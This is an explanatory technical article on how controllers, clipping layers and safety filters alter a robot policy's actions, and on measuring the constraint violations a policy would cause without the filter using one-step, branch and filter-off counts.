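# Attributing constraint violations when controllers and safety filters change a robot policy's actions

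## What happens to a policy's action before the robot moves?

A robot policy is a rule for choosing a robot's next action from what it senses. Engineers once wrote most policies by hand, but many are now neural networks that learn from recorded demonstrations or by trial and error. Other software usually processes a network's output before it reaches the motors. This software converts units, limits extreme values, calculates joint torques and, on some robots, checks commands for danger and changes unsafe ones. If the robot then finishes its task without hitting anything, a recording of its motion can't show whether the policy or the other software was responsible. Attribution means tracing each constraint violation, whether it happened or was prevented, to the part of the system that caused it.

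The policy proposes the raw action, a_raw, and the robot receives the executed action, a_exec. The layers that process the action in between make up the safety stack, although several of them exist mainly for reasons other than safety.

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy maps camera images and a language instruction directly to robot actions. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, ran two such policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, on a Franka Panda arm. Each policy took in the joint states, images from two cameras and an instruction for a task such as putting a sponge into a basket. It output a desired displacement of the arm's hand (its "end effector") and a gripper width. The policy ran 15 times a second, and the controller beneath it ran 1,000 times a second.

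Such policies often predict a chunk of H actions at once, execute the first m, and only then take new images and predict again. This complicates attribution because, if a filter changes the second action of a chunk, the remaining actions were planned for a path the robot is no longer on. An action proposed late in the chunk may be dangerous only because the earlier correction moved the robot off that path.

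A constraint marks some states of the robot and its surroundings as forbidden. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2024), in *The Safety Filter*, call the forbidden states the failure set and all other states the constraint set. Their "safe set" contains only the states from which the robot can stay out of the failure set forever. A drone flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it satisfies the constraint until it hits the obstacle, but it is already outside the safe set.

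To count violations, researchers use a cost signal, a number that the simulator or test rig computes at every time step. In the simplest case, it is 1 if the state is in the failure set and 0 otherwise, and its sum over an episode is the violation count. Much of safe reinforcement learning relies on this signal. The usual formulation is a constrained Markov decision process, in which the policy has to maximise its reward while keeping its expected total cost under a limit. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that such methods typically tolerate temporary violations during learning.

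The number of violations counted depends on how many steps are checked per second. A contact that lasts a fifth of a second adds 4 to the total at 20 steps a second and 200 at 1,000. The count also depends on which action produced the state. An ordinary cost signal scores the state the robot reaches after the whole stack of controllers and safety filters has acted, so it counts executed violations and can miss unsafe actions that the policy proposed but the stack corrected (masking).

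### From the network's output to joint torques

One example of the upper layers is in robosuite, a simulator researchers use for manipulation tasks. Its standard arm controller takes six numbers, three for moving the hand and three for turning it. According to robosuite's *Composite Controllers*, the simulator clips each number to the range from −1 to 1, then rescales it so that 1 becomes 0.05 metres of movement or 0.5 radians of rotation.

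Suppose the policy outputs 1.8 for "forward". Clipping reduces this to 1, which puts the hand's target 5 centimetres ahead instead of 9. An output of exactly 1 gives the same target. The scaling function in robosuite returns only the rescaled action, so anyone who wants to tell 1.8 from 1 later needs to save the policy's output before it is passed to that function.

Other software scales the action before clipping it. UniLabSim's *Hardware Safety Layers* describes a deployment script for the G1 humanoid that multiplies the action by 2.0, adds default joint angles and then clips the result to the joint limits. In a log, a clipped action from robosuite means that a number left the network's nominal range, which may have no physical significance, while one from the G1 script means that the policy commanded a posture outside the robot's configured joint limits.

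Next comes the low-level controller, which turns the target into torques. For the hand's position, the control law is

τ = Jᵀ Λ [k_p (p_d − p) − k_v v]

Here τ is the set of joint torques, p_d the target position, p the current position and v the hand's velocity. The gains k_p and k_v set the stiffness and the damping. Λ is the arm's inertia expressed at the hand, and J, the Jacobian matrix, relates joint velocities to hand velocity (ᵀ marks its transpose). A similar term handles rotation. In robosuite, the policy supplies 20 actions a second by default. The controller recomputes the torques several times for each action, keeping the target fixed as the arm moves.

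The controller works like a damped spring, and the hand may not reach the target before the next action. If a tabletop is in the way, the hand presses on it. With the default gain of 150 and a target at most 0.05 metres away, the spring term can command an acceleration of at most 7.5 metres per second squared along any axis at the start of a step. The clipping range therefore limits how hard the simulated arm pushes.

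### What a real arm adds

The Franka Research 3 is a seven-joint research arm. Its software library, libfranka, exchanges commands and measurements with the arm's control computer 1,000 times a second. The manufacturer, Franka Robotics, provides two optional functions that can alter a command before it leaves the user's computer. A low-pass filter smooths the command, and a rate limiter caps how fast it can change. According to Franka Robotics' *CHANGELOG*, the rate limiter was introduced in June 2018, on by default, and has been off by default since September 2022. Two laboratories running the same program on different versions of the library may therefore have different stacks without knowing it.

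The arm's control computer can change the command further. If data packets go missing, it extrapolates the command from previous ones, and it stops the motion after 20 milliseconds without any packet. If the user commands the hand's position, the computer may also adjust the command to avoid singularities, postures in which the arm loses a direction of movement. These changes make a_exec differ from a_raw for reasons unrelated to obstacles.

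The robot's hard limits apply next. Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* separates recommended conditions from necessary ones. If a trajectory misses a recommended condition, the arm adjusts it and continues, but a command that breaks a necessary condition aborts the motion. The hand may move at up to 3.0 metres per second and turn at up to 2.5 radians per second. The torque limit is 87 newton metres for the first four joints and 12 for the last three. Joint speed limits also tighten towards the end of a joint's range, so the same joint command can be allowed in one posture and abort the motion in another. For example, the first joint can turn at 2.62 radians per second in mid-range, but the published formula allows only about 0.44 when the joint is 0.1 radians from its stop and moving towards it.

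The two stacks can treat the same raw action very differently. The simulator's largest rotation is 0.5 radians in a twentieth of a second. If a user spread that rotation evenly over the step and sent it to the Franka arm, the commanded speed would be 10 radians a second, four times the limit. The real arm would stop with an error, whereas the simulated hand would lag behind its target.

The last layers stop the arm regardless of the command. Franka's reflex halts the motion when the estimated external force or torque passes a threshold set by the user. Franka Robotics warns that these monitoring features don't conform to any safety standard and don't guarantee safety. The safety-rated protective stop that industrial robot standards require is a separate function. The UniLabSim checklist also includes a button that lets the operator cut the torque immediately, and a watchdog that holds the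 last safe target or puts the robot into a safe state if the policy stops sending actions.

Some changes to a policy's action leave a trace in the robot's reported state, but those made by gentler layers are harder to detect. Franka Robotics' *Robot State* lists fields for current errors, errors from the last motion, contacts, collisions and the arm's mode. Franka Robotics' *robot_state.h File Reference* lists separate modes for a reflex and a stop by the user.

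| Layer | Effect on the command | Evidence that it acted |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping and rescaling (robosuite) | Cuts each number to ±1, then converts it | The function returns only the rescaled action |
| Arm controller (robosuite) | Turns the target into torques | The function returns only torques |
| Smoothing, rate limiting, extrapolation (Franka Robotics) | Alters the command or fills in a missing one | A mismatch between the value sent and the value in the next robot state |
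| Avoidance of singularities (Franka Robotics) | Alters the commanded hand motion | The robot state holds both the commanded and the desired values |
| Necessary limits (Franka Robotics) | Aborts the motion | An error |
| Reflex (Franka Robotics) | Stops the arm | An error and a change of mode |

Layers that stop the robot report the stop, but when a layer alters a command and lets the motion continue, users mostly have to compare its input and output to find the change. Even a reported stop can be missing from test results. For example, libfranka has a command that clears errors automatically, so a program can hit a limit, recover and finish the task. A test that keeps only the final outcome will then show a success with no sign of the stop.

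Layers are numbered 1 to K from the policy downwards, and a_k is the action that leaves layer k, with a_0 = a_raw and a_K = a_exec. Layer k intervenes at a time step if a_k differs from a_(k−1), and its correction size is the distance ‖a_k − a_(k−1)‖. Both actions must be in the same coordinates, so a change of units, such as converting 1 to 5 centimetres, does not count as an intervention, whereas reducing 1.8 to 1 does.

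### The safety filter

Most of the layers so far know nothing about the glass on the table. A safety filter does, or should. Hsu and colleagues define it as an automatic process that monitors the robot at run time and modifies the intended action when it judges this necessary to prevent a catastrophic failure. It has three parts:

- The monitor estimates how safe the proposed action is. It may evaluate a precomputed safety function, or simulate where the action would lead.
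- The fallback is a control strategy whose purpose is to keep the robot safe, such as braking to rest.
- The intervention rule determines when and how the filter changes the action.

Cao and colleagues write the most common rule as a threshold. If the monitor's safety margin Δ(x, a) for action a in state x exceeds a minimum Δ_min, the action passes unchanged. Otherwise, the fallback's action replaces it.

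A safety filter can sit at different points in the control stack. Huang and colleagues put theirs directly after the policy, where it corrects the desired displacement of the hand. The controller and the arm's own limits can still change the filter's output, so the filtered action may not be a_exec.

There are four common ways to intervene. Clipping cuts each component of the action back to a fixed range and pays no attention to where the obstacle is. Projection moves the action to the nearest one that satisfies the safety condition in the present state. (Clipping is the special case in which the permitted actions form a fixed box.)

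Replacement discards the proposed action and executes a fallback action instead. In model predictive shielding, for example, the filter simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback. If the fallback could still bring the robot into a known safe set, the filter lets the proposed action through. Otherwise, it switches to the fallback, which the previous cycle's check has already shown can reach the safe set from the current state. Hsu and colleagues note that if a policy repeatedly proposes actions that would leave the safe set, control can switch back and forth at the boundary and make the robot move erratically.

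Stopping the robot is the crudest option. An arm at rest and clear of obstacles stays clear if nothing else in the scene moves, but a drone that cuts its motors falls.

Cao and colleagues propose a blend instead, a_exec = (1 − λ)a_raw + λa_safe, where a_safe is the fallback's action and the weight λ rises from 0 to 1 with the estimated risk. Any λ above zero changes the action unless the two actions agree, so the intervention has no clear starting point.

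All four ways lose information. Cao and colleagues observe that a filter can turn different unsafe proposals into the same action, which hampers learning because the policy gets the same outcome for all of them. This also makes attribution harder, since a mild overreach and a violent lunge can result in the same executed action.

In principle, a perfect filter could override only actions that would immediately take the robot out of the largest possible safe set. According to Hsu and colleagues, computing that set on a grid becomes impractical beyond about six continuous state variables. A seven-joint arm already has fourteen, counting the position and velocity of each joint. Most practical filters use a smaller safe set, so they also correct some harmless actions.

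### The control-barrier condition

Many projection filters rest on a control barrier function. This is a function h(x) of the robot's state x that is positive inside a safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. For an arm, h might be the gap between the hand and an obstacle. The method assumes that the state changes according to

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)a

where ẋ is the rate of change of the state, a the action, f(x) the change that would happen without any command, and g(x) a matrix that describes how strongly each component of the action drives each component of the state. An action satisfies the barrier condition if

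∇h(x)ᵀ [f(x) + g(x)a] + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The gradient ∇h(x) points in the direction in which h increases fastest, so the first term is the rate at which the action changes h. The function α is strictly increasing with α(0) = 0; a simple choice is α(h) = γh with a positive constant γ. The condition lets h fall quickly when it is large, more slowly as it approaches zero, and not at all at zero. If the robot starts inside the safe set and every action satisfies the condition, the robot stays inside.

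To enforce this, the filter solves a small optimisation at each step. It looks for the action a that minimises

½‖a − a_in‖² subject to the barrier condition

where a_in is the action entering the filter, equal to a_raw if the filter comes first. The condition is linear in a apart from a constant, which makes this a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers solve fast enough for real-time control. With a single condition and no other bounds one can even write the answer down. Let r be the left-hand side of the condition at a_in. If r is zero or more, nothing changes. If r is negative, the correction points along g(x)ᵀ∇h(x) and has size −r/‖g(x)ᵀ∇h(x)‖.

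Suppose a hand is 10 centimetres from a glass, the action is its speed towards the glass, and γ = 2 per second. The condition allows at most 0.2 metres a second. This limit drops to 0.02 at a gap of 1 centimetre, but movement away from the glass is always allowed. If the policy proposes 0.5 at 10 centimetres, the filter passes on 0.2, and the correction size is 0.3. At 20 actions a second, the raw command would have moved the hand only 2.5 centimetres before the next action, so a one-step prediction would show no raw violation even though the filter intervened.

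The guarantee holds only if every state in the safe set has at least one available action that satisfies the inequality. Hsu and colleagues say that finding functions with this property is still an open research problem for complex robots. Their version of the optimisation considers only actions that the actuators can deliver. The version that Huang and colleagues give in their paper has no such limit, so a later clipping layer could reduce a correction enough that the final action violates the inequality.

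h covers only what its designer included. Huang and colleagues locate the obstacle in a camera image, fit one ellipsoid to its depth measurements and another to the robot's hand, and keep the two apart. That condition doesn't cover the robot's elbow sweeping a cup off the table, so the filter wouldn't intervene to prevent it.

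## Why can a policy with no recorded violations still be dangerous?

When a safety filter covers every hazard and never fails, the violation count is zero for every policy, including one that proposes a collision at every step. If the filter ignores the robot's elbow, however, a test can still count the cups that the elbow knocks over.

Consider a gripper that starts 10 centimetres from a fragile object and runs for 20 steps. At each step, the policy proposes how far to move towards the object. The filter keeps the gripper at least 1 centimetre away by shortening any move that would bring it closer. If the current distance is d and the proposed move is a, the executed move is min(a, d − 1). Now compare three policies:

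- A always proposes 3 centimetres.
- B proposes min(3, d − 1), so it never exceeds what the filter allows.
- C proposes min(3, d − 0.5), which would bring it to rest half a centimetre from the object.

| Step | Distance before the step (cm) | A proposes | B proposes | C proposes | Executed move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
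| 4 to 20 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

With the filter, all three policies produce the executed distances 10, 7, 4, 1, 1 and so on, with no violation. Without it, A would drive into the object on the fourth step, C would enter the 1-centimetre margin without touching the object, and B would move as before.

More testing with the filter on wouldn't distinguish the three policies. From any starting distance d of at least 1 centimetre, the executed move is min(3, d − 1) centimetres for all three, so any measure that depends only on the executed motion gives them the same score.

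A filter that stops the gripper whenever a proposed move is too long, instead of shortening the move, can make the policies look different without showing which are dangerous. From a start at 9 centimetres, A and C get stuck 3 centimetres from the object, while B continues to 1 centimetre. All three still have zero violations, and someone reading the results would probably think A and C are overcautious.

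### The filter as part of the environment

In reinforcement learning, the environment is everything that turns a policy's action into a new state and a reward. If the filter counts as part of the environment, the gripper example becomes a general result. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, supply the definitions. They write Ω* for the largest safe set and A_safe(s) for the actions that are certain to keep the robot inside Ω* when it is in state s. A perfect filter φ meets two conditions in every state of Ω*:

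- φ(s, a) lies in A_safe(s) for every proposed action a.
- φ(s, a) = a if a already lies in A_safe(s).

From the policy's side, the world then follows the filtered transition rule

P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a))

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′ when no filter intervenes.

Let J(π) be the expected violation count over an episode under policy π, and suppose the episode starts in Ω*. Whatever action π proposes, φ returns one that keeps the next state in Ω*, so the robot stays in Ω* for the whole episode. Since Ω* contains no failure states, J(π) = 0 for every policy π, whether it picks actions at random, was trained to cause failures, or is B. The violation count from executed actions therefore can't rank policies by their own risk.

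This argument holds whenever the filter's output is always safe, even if the filter corrects more than necessary. A filter that also blocks many harmless actions hides unsafe proposals just as thoroughly, provided it keeps the robot inside some smaller set of states that the robot never has to leave.

Oh and colleagues also prove that if a policy might choose an action outside A_safe(s) in some state s of Ω*, then without the filter it has a nonzero probability of eventually reaching a failure state from s. This is because the action may take the robot out of Ω*, where no fixed policy can guarantee safety. If one could, the states from which it succeeded could be added to Ω*, but Ω* is already the largest such set.

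The proof only separates policies that are safe alone from those that aren't. It doesn't establish how large the probability is or how often the robot would visit the state in question. If the constraint on the gripper is the 1-centimetre margin, A and C both count as unsafe, although only A would hit the object. A useful measure of raw risk has to distinguish between them. Whether that risk matters while the filter keeps working is a separate question.

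People sometimes disagree about whether "the policy" is safe because they count different components as part of it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training with a projection filter. In "safe environment" learning, the policy is the network alone, and the filter is part of the environment. In "safe policy" learning, the filter is the last layer of the policy, and training passes gradients back through it. In both cases, the network maps the state to a raw action, and the filter maps that to the executed action.

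Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable expected reward is also the same. For one family of algorithms, which use randomised policies and estimate the value of states but not of individual actions, the two approaches produce identical training updates. Yet a network can be safe with the filter and unsafe without it, so anyone who reports zero violations for a policy should specify whether they tested the network alone or with the filter.

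### Separating safety from performance

Engineers often worry that a filter will limit how well a policy can learn its task, because it interferes with exploration. Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter need not do so. They assume that every episode starts in Ω*, that the environment and the filter don't change over time, and that rewards are bounded. Under these assumptions, their theorem makes three claims:

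- The robot stays in Ω* throughout training, whichever algorithm trains the policy.
- An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges with the filter in place.
- A policy that is optimal in the filtered environment, when run through the same filter, earns as much reward as the best policy that never violates the constraint.

The last claim follows because a perfect filter can output every safe action and no unsafe one. Choosing the best proposal in the filtered environment is therefore equivalent to choosing the best safe action in the original one. Both problems have the same equation for the optimal value, and since that equation has only one solution, their optimal values are equal.

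The filter can provide all of the safety while the policy learns only the task. Good task performance is therefore no evidence that the policy proposes safe actions. If the gripper's reward rises as it approaches the object, then A, B and C are all optimal in the filtered environment, and the theorem gives no reason to expect training to produce B rather than A or C. Oh and colleagues recommend deploying the policy with the filter it trained with, and their guarantee covers only that combination.

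Experiments to test the theory used Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. The robot was a small car with two driven wheels. In the Goal task, it had to reach a target without hitting any of four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it earned more reward for driving fast along a circle, again inside a wall. The car's observations had 72 dimensions in Goal and 40 in Circle, far too many to compute Ω* on a grid.

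Neither of the two filters in the tests was therefore perfect. Both used a fallback policy and a safety estimate that the researchers had trained by reinforcement learning, but they checked actions differently:

- The rollout-based filter used the same kind of check as model predictive shielding. It let an action through if the car came almost to a standstill within 100 simulated steps. A stopped car stays safe in these tasks, so the researchers consider this filter provably valid even though its fallback is learned.
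- The value-based filter only compared the learned safety estimate with a threshold, without simulating anything.

Oh and colleagues used the soft actor-critic algorithm to train policies with each filter in place. For comparison, they also ran the algorithm without a filter, ending each episode at the first violation, and ran constrained policy optimisation, a method for constrained Markov decision processes. They trained each method five times and compared violations after 100,000 steps in Goal and 150,000 in Circle.

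With the rollout-based filter, no violations occurred in either task. The value-based filter allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with either unfiltered method. Constrained policy optimisation had the most violations in Goal, and unfiltered soft actor-critic had the most in Circle. The filters didn't reduce task performance. In Goal, policies trained behind the two filters earned nearly identical rewards, while constrained policy optimisation earned much less within the same number of steps and caught up only with longer training. In Circle, policies trained behind the rollout-based filter earned clearly more than those from any other method.

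The violation curves over training also illustrate masking. For unfiltered soft actor-critic, total violations rose and then levelled off. Because there was no filter, the levelling off suggests that the policy had learned to avoid the walls and pillars. With the rollout-based filter, the total stayed at zero from the first step, before the policy had learned anything. The flat line is therefore evidence that the filter worked, but it would look the same whether or not the policy ever learned to avoid obstacles.

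The violations that the value-based filter let through are harder to interpret because they result from both the policy's proposals and the filter's errors. The researchers tried several thresholds for this filter and chose the one with the highest reward and the fewest violations, so the reported total partly depends on that choice.

If a filter sometimes fails, violation counts can in principle reveal differences between policies, but this may take a long test. Suppose a filter misses one unsafe proposal in 1,000, at random. A policy that makes five such proposals per episode would cause a violation about once in 200 episodes, while one that makes a single unsafe proposal every 20 episodes would cause a violation about once in 20,000. A test of 100 episodes would more likely than not show zero violations for both. A learned filter's errors are also unlikely to be random. They may cluster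 in states that were rare in its training, so a policy that happens to visit those states would look worse than one that makes unsafe proposals just as often in other states.

### Action aliasing

Markgraf and colleagues use the term "action aliasing" for the effect Cao and colleagues observed, in which a filter turns different unsafe proposals into the same action. They work out exactly which proposals a projection filter makes indistinguishable, assuming that the set of safe actions is convex, meaning a straight line between any two safe actions stays inside the set.

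Take a safe action u_b on the boundary of this set. The directions that point straight out from it form the normal cone:

N(u_b) = {n : nᵀ(u − u_b) ≤ 0 for every safe action u}

Any unsafe action of the form u_b + ζn, with n in the cone and ζ > 0, projects back to the safe action u_b, so all of these actions lead to the same next state and the same reward. They lie along a single line where the boundary is smooth and fill a wedge at a corner, where the cone is wider.

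Suppose the gripper can also move sideways and is 1 centimetre from a flat object, so the filter removes all forward movement and leaves sideways movement unchanged. Proposals of 3 centimetres forward and 2 to the left, and of 0.5 forward and 2 to the left, both become 2 to the left. A proposal of 3 forward and 2 to the right becomes 2 to the right. The executed action therefore shows the sideways movement the policy proposed, but not how far forward it proposed to move. That forward distance determines whether the unfiltered gripper would have stopped short of the object or hit it.

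Aliasing also affects training. Many algorithms use a second network, the critic, to estimate q(x, u), the total future reward after taking action u in state x. The policy then shifts towards actions with higher estimates. If the filter is part of the environment, every unsafe action that projects to u_b has the same true value as u_b:

q(x, u_b + ζn) = q(x, u_b)

An accurate critic has no slope in the direction away from the safe set, so it gives training no gradient to move an unsafe proposal back. Markgraf and colleagues call this a "flat-lining critic".

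An experiment with a simulated quadrotor that has to balance illustrates this. A critic was trained for one fixed state, and the policy's action then took 50 steps in the direction that raised the critic's estimate. Without a filter, the action reached the best safe action. With the filter in the environment, it stayed outside the safe set, and projecting it onto that set did not give the best safe action either.

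In a similar example, a point-like vehicle had to get around an obstacle to reach its goal. The policy settled on an unsafe action whose nearest safe action was also the best safe one. Projection would replace the unsafe action with the best safe one, so the executed behaviour could look ideal while the policy still proposed an unsafe action.

Both illustrations use a single state and a critic that approximates the true values well. Markgraf and colleagues note that an imperfect critic may have some slope where the true values are flat, which can help the policy escape. This may be why aliasing did less damage in their full training runs, which covered four tasks and used TD3, an algorithm with deterministic policies. Training was stable with the filter in the environment. When the filter was part of the policy, several runs failed to converge, because differentiating through the projection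 removes the outward part of the gradient however accurate the critic is. They also tested penalties for corrections, which give the policy a reason to return to the safe set.

Ordinary clipping also causes aliasing. *Expected Policy Gradients for Reinforcement Learning* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2018) describes a policy whose output is clipped to a fixed range. If two sampled outputs fall beyond the same limit, they become the same action and earn the same reward, so the learner can't tell from these samples whether its output is too large or too small. It has to sample an output within the range, which could take a long time if the policy has drifted far outside it. This clipping doesn't depend on obstacles or safety conditions, so it can hide how extreme a policy's outputs are even on a robot without a safety filter.

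### Cost computed before or after clipping

A simulator can also mask violations through the choice of the quantity on which it bases the cost. Take a joint with a torque limit of 87 newton metres, like the first four joints of the Franka arm, and a cost equal to any excess:

c(τ) = max(0, |τ| − 87)

Suppose the torque limit is 87, and the controller calculates a torque of 90 for one policy's action and 400 for another's. The costs, measured as the excess over the limit, are 3 and 313 before clipping. Clipping reduces both torques to 87 and both costs to zero. The cost after clipping would be zero for any policy, just as executed violations are with a perfect filter. A penalty on the square of the clipped torque would still discourage effort below the limit, but it would stay at 87² = 7,569 for any calculated torque above it.

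A real example is the basic motor model in Isaac Lab, a widely used framework for training robots in simulation. According to Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.actuators.actuator_pd*, the model first calculates a "computed" torque from the errors in a joint's position and velocity, plus any torque that the user adds directly. It then clips this torque to a limit based on the motor's maximum and uses the result, the "applied" torque, to drive the simulated joint.

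A check that reads only the applied torque can't detect a request above the limit. Isaac Lab therefore has a function, `joint_effort_out_of_limit`, that compares the requested torque with the applied torque. If they differ, the request was above the limit and was clipped.

However, this comparison was reversed until version 0.45.3, dated 20 August 2025, according to Isaac Lab's *Extensions Changelog*. The function reported a violation when the torques were equal instead of when they differed, so it flagged joints that were within their limits and missed those whose torque the motor model had cut.

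An environment can use this function to end an episode. The faulty version would probably have ended ordinary episodes almost immediately, and a user would likely notice that. The same mistake in a function that only logged violations could go unnoticed for longer. A policy that constantly demanded too much torque would then have a clean record.

A large computed torque isn't always a sign of danger, though. A policy can set a distant target for a joint to get the motor's full torque, and the clipped torque may be what the designer wanted. The constraint cost computed from the torque before clipping measures how much the policy relies on the limit. To tell whether the unclipped command would cause harm, we need a model of how the robot would respond to it.

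Joint positions raise the same issue. The penalty in Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards* reads each joint's position in the simulation and adds up how far the joints are beyond their "soft" limits. Suppose a joint has a soft limit of 2 radians, and one policy sets a target of 2.1 radians while another sets 5. If the torque limit or an obstacle holds the joint at 1.9 radians in both cases, neither policy receives a penalty. This is sensible if the aim is to keep the joint itself within its limits, but it doesn't show which policy set the more extreme target.

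The gap between the request and the recorded position widens if another layer protects the joint limits. Jiminy, another robot simulator, has an optional block that does this. As a joint approaches its soft limit, the block reduces the speed it allows in that direction, reaching zero at the limit. It then bounds the motor torque based on the difference between the joint's actual and allowed speeds. If the joint is at rest exactly at its upper limit, the block allows no torque that pushes it further, so commands of 1 and 50 newton metres in that direction both become zero, and neither can be detected from the joint's position. A cost meant to register the push would have to read the torque command before it enters the block.

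## How can violations be counted for actions that were never executed?

A log of raw actions shows what a policy proposed, but not what would have happened if the robot had executed it. To decide whether an unexecuted action would have been a violation, engineers have to predict its outcome with a model of the robot and its surroundings. They also have to choose how long the policy acts without correction in that prediction, and the count depends on whether they choose a single step, everything after the filter intervened, or the whole episode.

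### Three counts

The one-step count adds up the raw violations in an episode that ran with the filter on. At each step t, a model f̂ predicts the next state from the robot's actual state x_t and the raw action:

R = Σ_t 1[f̂(x_t, a_raw,t) ∈ F]

F is the failure set, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. R estimates how many proposals would have broken the constraint immediately. (Wang (2026), in *Who Earns the Safety?*, uses a version that measures how far the predicted state lies beyond the limit.)

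The branch count relies on longer simulations. The simulator saves its complete state s_t when the filter intervenes. Later, it restores that state and lets the policy continue without the filter for up to H steps. Each such continuation is a branch rollout. With K of them from the same saved state, the estimated probability of a violation is

b_t = (1/K) Σ_k 1[rollout k from s_t enters F within H steps]

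Consecutive interventions usually concern the same hazard, so the branch count B sums b_t over only the first step of each unbroken run of interventions. It estimates how many violations the policy would have caused if the filter had stopped working at those steps.

The filter-off count uses whole episodes without the filter. Each of these filter-off rollouts has the same start state and random seed as an episode with the filter on:

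W = Σ_i 1[episode i enters F with the filter off]

Divided by the number of episodes, W estimates how often the policy would break the constraint if it always ran alone.

The gripper example from the previous section shows how the counts differ. Policy A always proposes moving 3 centimetres towards the object, B never proposes more than the filter allows, and C would stop half a centimetre short of the object. Suppose touching the object counts as a violation and ends the episode.

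| Policy | Interventions | One-step count R | Branch count B | Filter-off count W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 | 17 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

From step 4 onwards, every action A proposes would hit the object, so each of the 17 remaining steps adds one intervention and one raw violation. The 17 interventions form a single run. A branch from the first step of that run ends in a collision, and so does the whole episode without the filter. C also triggers 17 interventions, but the actions it proposes would never reach the object.

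If the constraint were the filter's 1-centimetre margin, C would score 17, 1 and 1, the same as A. A report therefore has to specify which constraint its predictions refer to, because that constraint may be less strict than the condition the filter enforces.

### Errors in the one-step count

A's 17 raw violations all involve the same object. If the episode lasted 100 steps, A would have 97. R therefore depends on how long the filter keeps the robot next to a hazard, as well as on how many hazards the policy would have hit. Grouping consecutive raw violations into one event helps, but a policy that alternates between safe and unsafe proposals would still produce several events for one object. Grouping them by the object in the predicted collision avoids this if the simulator can identify the object.

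One step is also often too short to reveal a violation. In the earlier example, the hand starts 10 centimetres from a glass and each raw action covers 2.5 centimetres, so the hand would reach the glass only on the fourth action. If the filter always kept the hand at least 5 centimetres away, no single raw action could reach the glass, and R would stay at zero for the whole episode. A cautious filter can therefore hide a policy's unsafe behaviour even when the count uses raw actions.

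How much the horizon matters depends on the constraint. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, simulated 24-step continuations of expert demonstrations in order to learn constraints that nobody had written down. They altered the expert's actions at random and kept the continuations with a higher predicted reward. To check the method, they then measured how many of these violated the true constraint at the first and the last step:

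| Simulated robot | Constraint on | Violating at step 1 | Violating at step 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Horizontal position | 0% | 83% |
| BlockedHopper | Angle of the foot joint | 8% | 72% |
| Ant | Forward speed | 87% | 81% |

An action changes a robot's speed almost at once but takes longer to change its position. A one-step count would have found most of the violations for the Ant and none for the HalfCheetah. These results don't estimate how often any policy breaks a constraint, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately selected continuations likely to be unsafe.

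Some filters already predict violations further ahead. *Shield-Loco* (2026) describes one for walking robots that uses the policy itself to simulate the planned contact points over several steps, and intervenes only if it predicts a violation. For such a filter, the number of interventions is a count of predicted violations over a longer horizon, and R computed from the same log could be much lower.

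Model error affects all three counts but is easiest to see in this one. C would stop half a centimetre from the object. If the model places the object's surface 0.6 centimetres too close, C's score rises from 0 to 17, while A's stays at 17. A longer log wouldn't average out this error, because the offset is the same at every step.

Engineers can measure part of the error by giving the model the executed actions and comparing its predictions with the recorded states. This test is least informative for the raw actions that a filter corrects, which are the ones that matter most. Those actions tend to be more extreme than the ones the robot executed, and a model that predicts gentle motion well may still be wrong about a hard impact.

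In *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty*, Johansson, Lindmark and colleagues (2025) handle unknown physical properties by repeating the prediction with different values. In their simulated task, an imitation-learned policy makes one robot arm pick up a box and hand it to another. They first simulate the whole task with a best guess for the box's mass and its friction against the grippers, then select the moments when the box is closest to slipping and when a motor is closest to its limit. From each of those moments, they recompute only the next step for combinations of mass and friction on a 48 × 48 grid. Each moment's risk score is the average of these results, weighted by how likely each combination is.

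The same procedure could replace every 0 or 1 in R with a probability. One weakness is that each recomputed step starts from the state predicted using the best guess. If the box is much heavier than the best guess, it might have slipped before the robot reached that state.

### Branching from a saved state

A branch rollout can leave the filter off for a single action or until the end. If the hand is 10 centimetres from the glass, one uncorrected action would leave it 7.5 centimetres away, where the filter could still stop it. If the filter stayed off, the hand would hit the glass on the fourth action. The single-action branch tests whether that correction was necessary. The branch count B uses the longer branch, which tests what the policy would have done by itself.

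In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) use the single-action version to label data. Their simulated robot is a ball in a U-shaped maze with a block somewhere in its path, and each action consists of five pushes. After each action, they simulate ten braking actions. If the ball touches a wall or the block at any point, they label the original action a hazard. By this definition, 16.8% of the random actions in their data were hazards.

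Mootz and colleagues then trained three filters that get information about the block only from camera images, and calibrated each to let through about 2% of the hazards. The filters also rejected between 16% and 32% of the safe actions, depending on how they encoded the images. C's combination of many interventions and no raw violations may therefore be common with learned filters.

Another problem with the one-step and branch counts is that both start from states the robot reached with the filter on, and the policy might never have reached those states alone. Huang and colleagues note that interventions can push a robot towards situations that were rare in its training data. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) reports that this often happened with a control barrier function, and that the policy then struggled to recover. If the policy proposes a collision in such a state, both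 counts attribute the violation to the policy, even though the filter helped create the situation.

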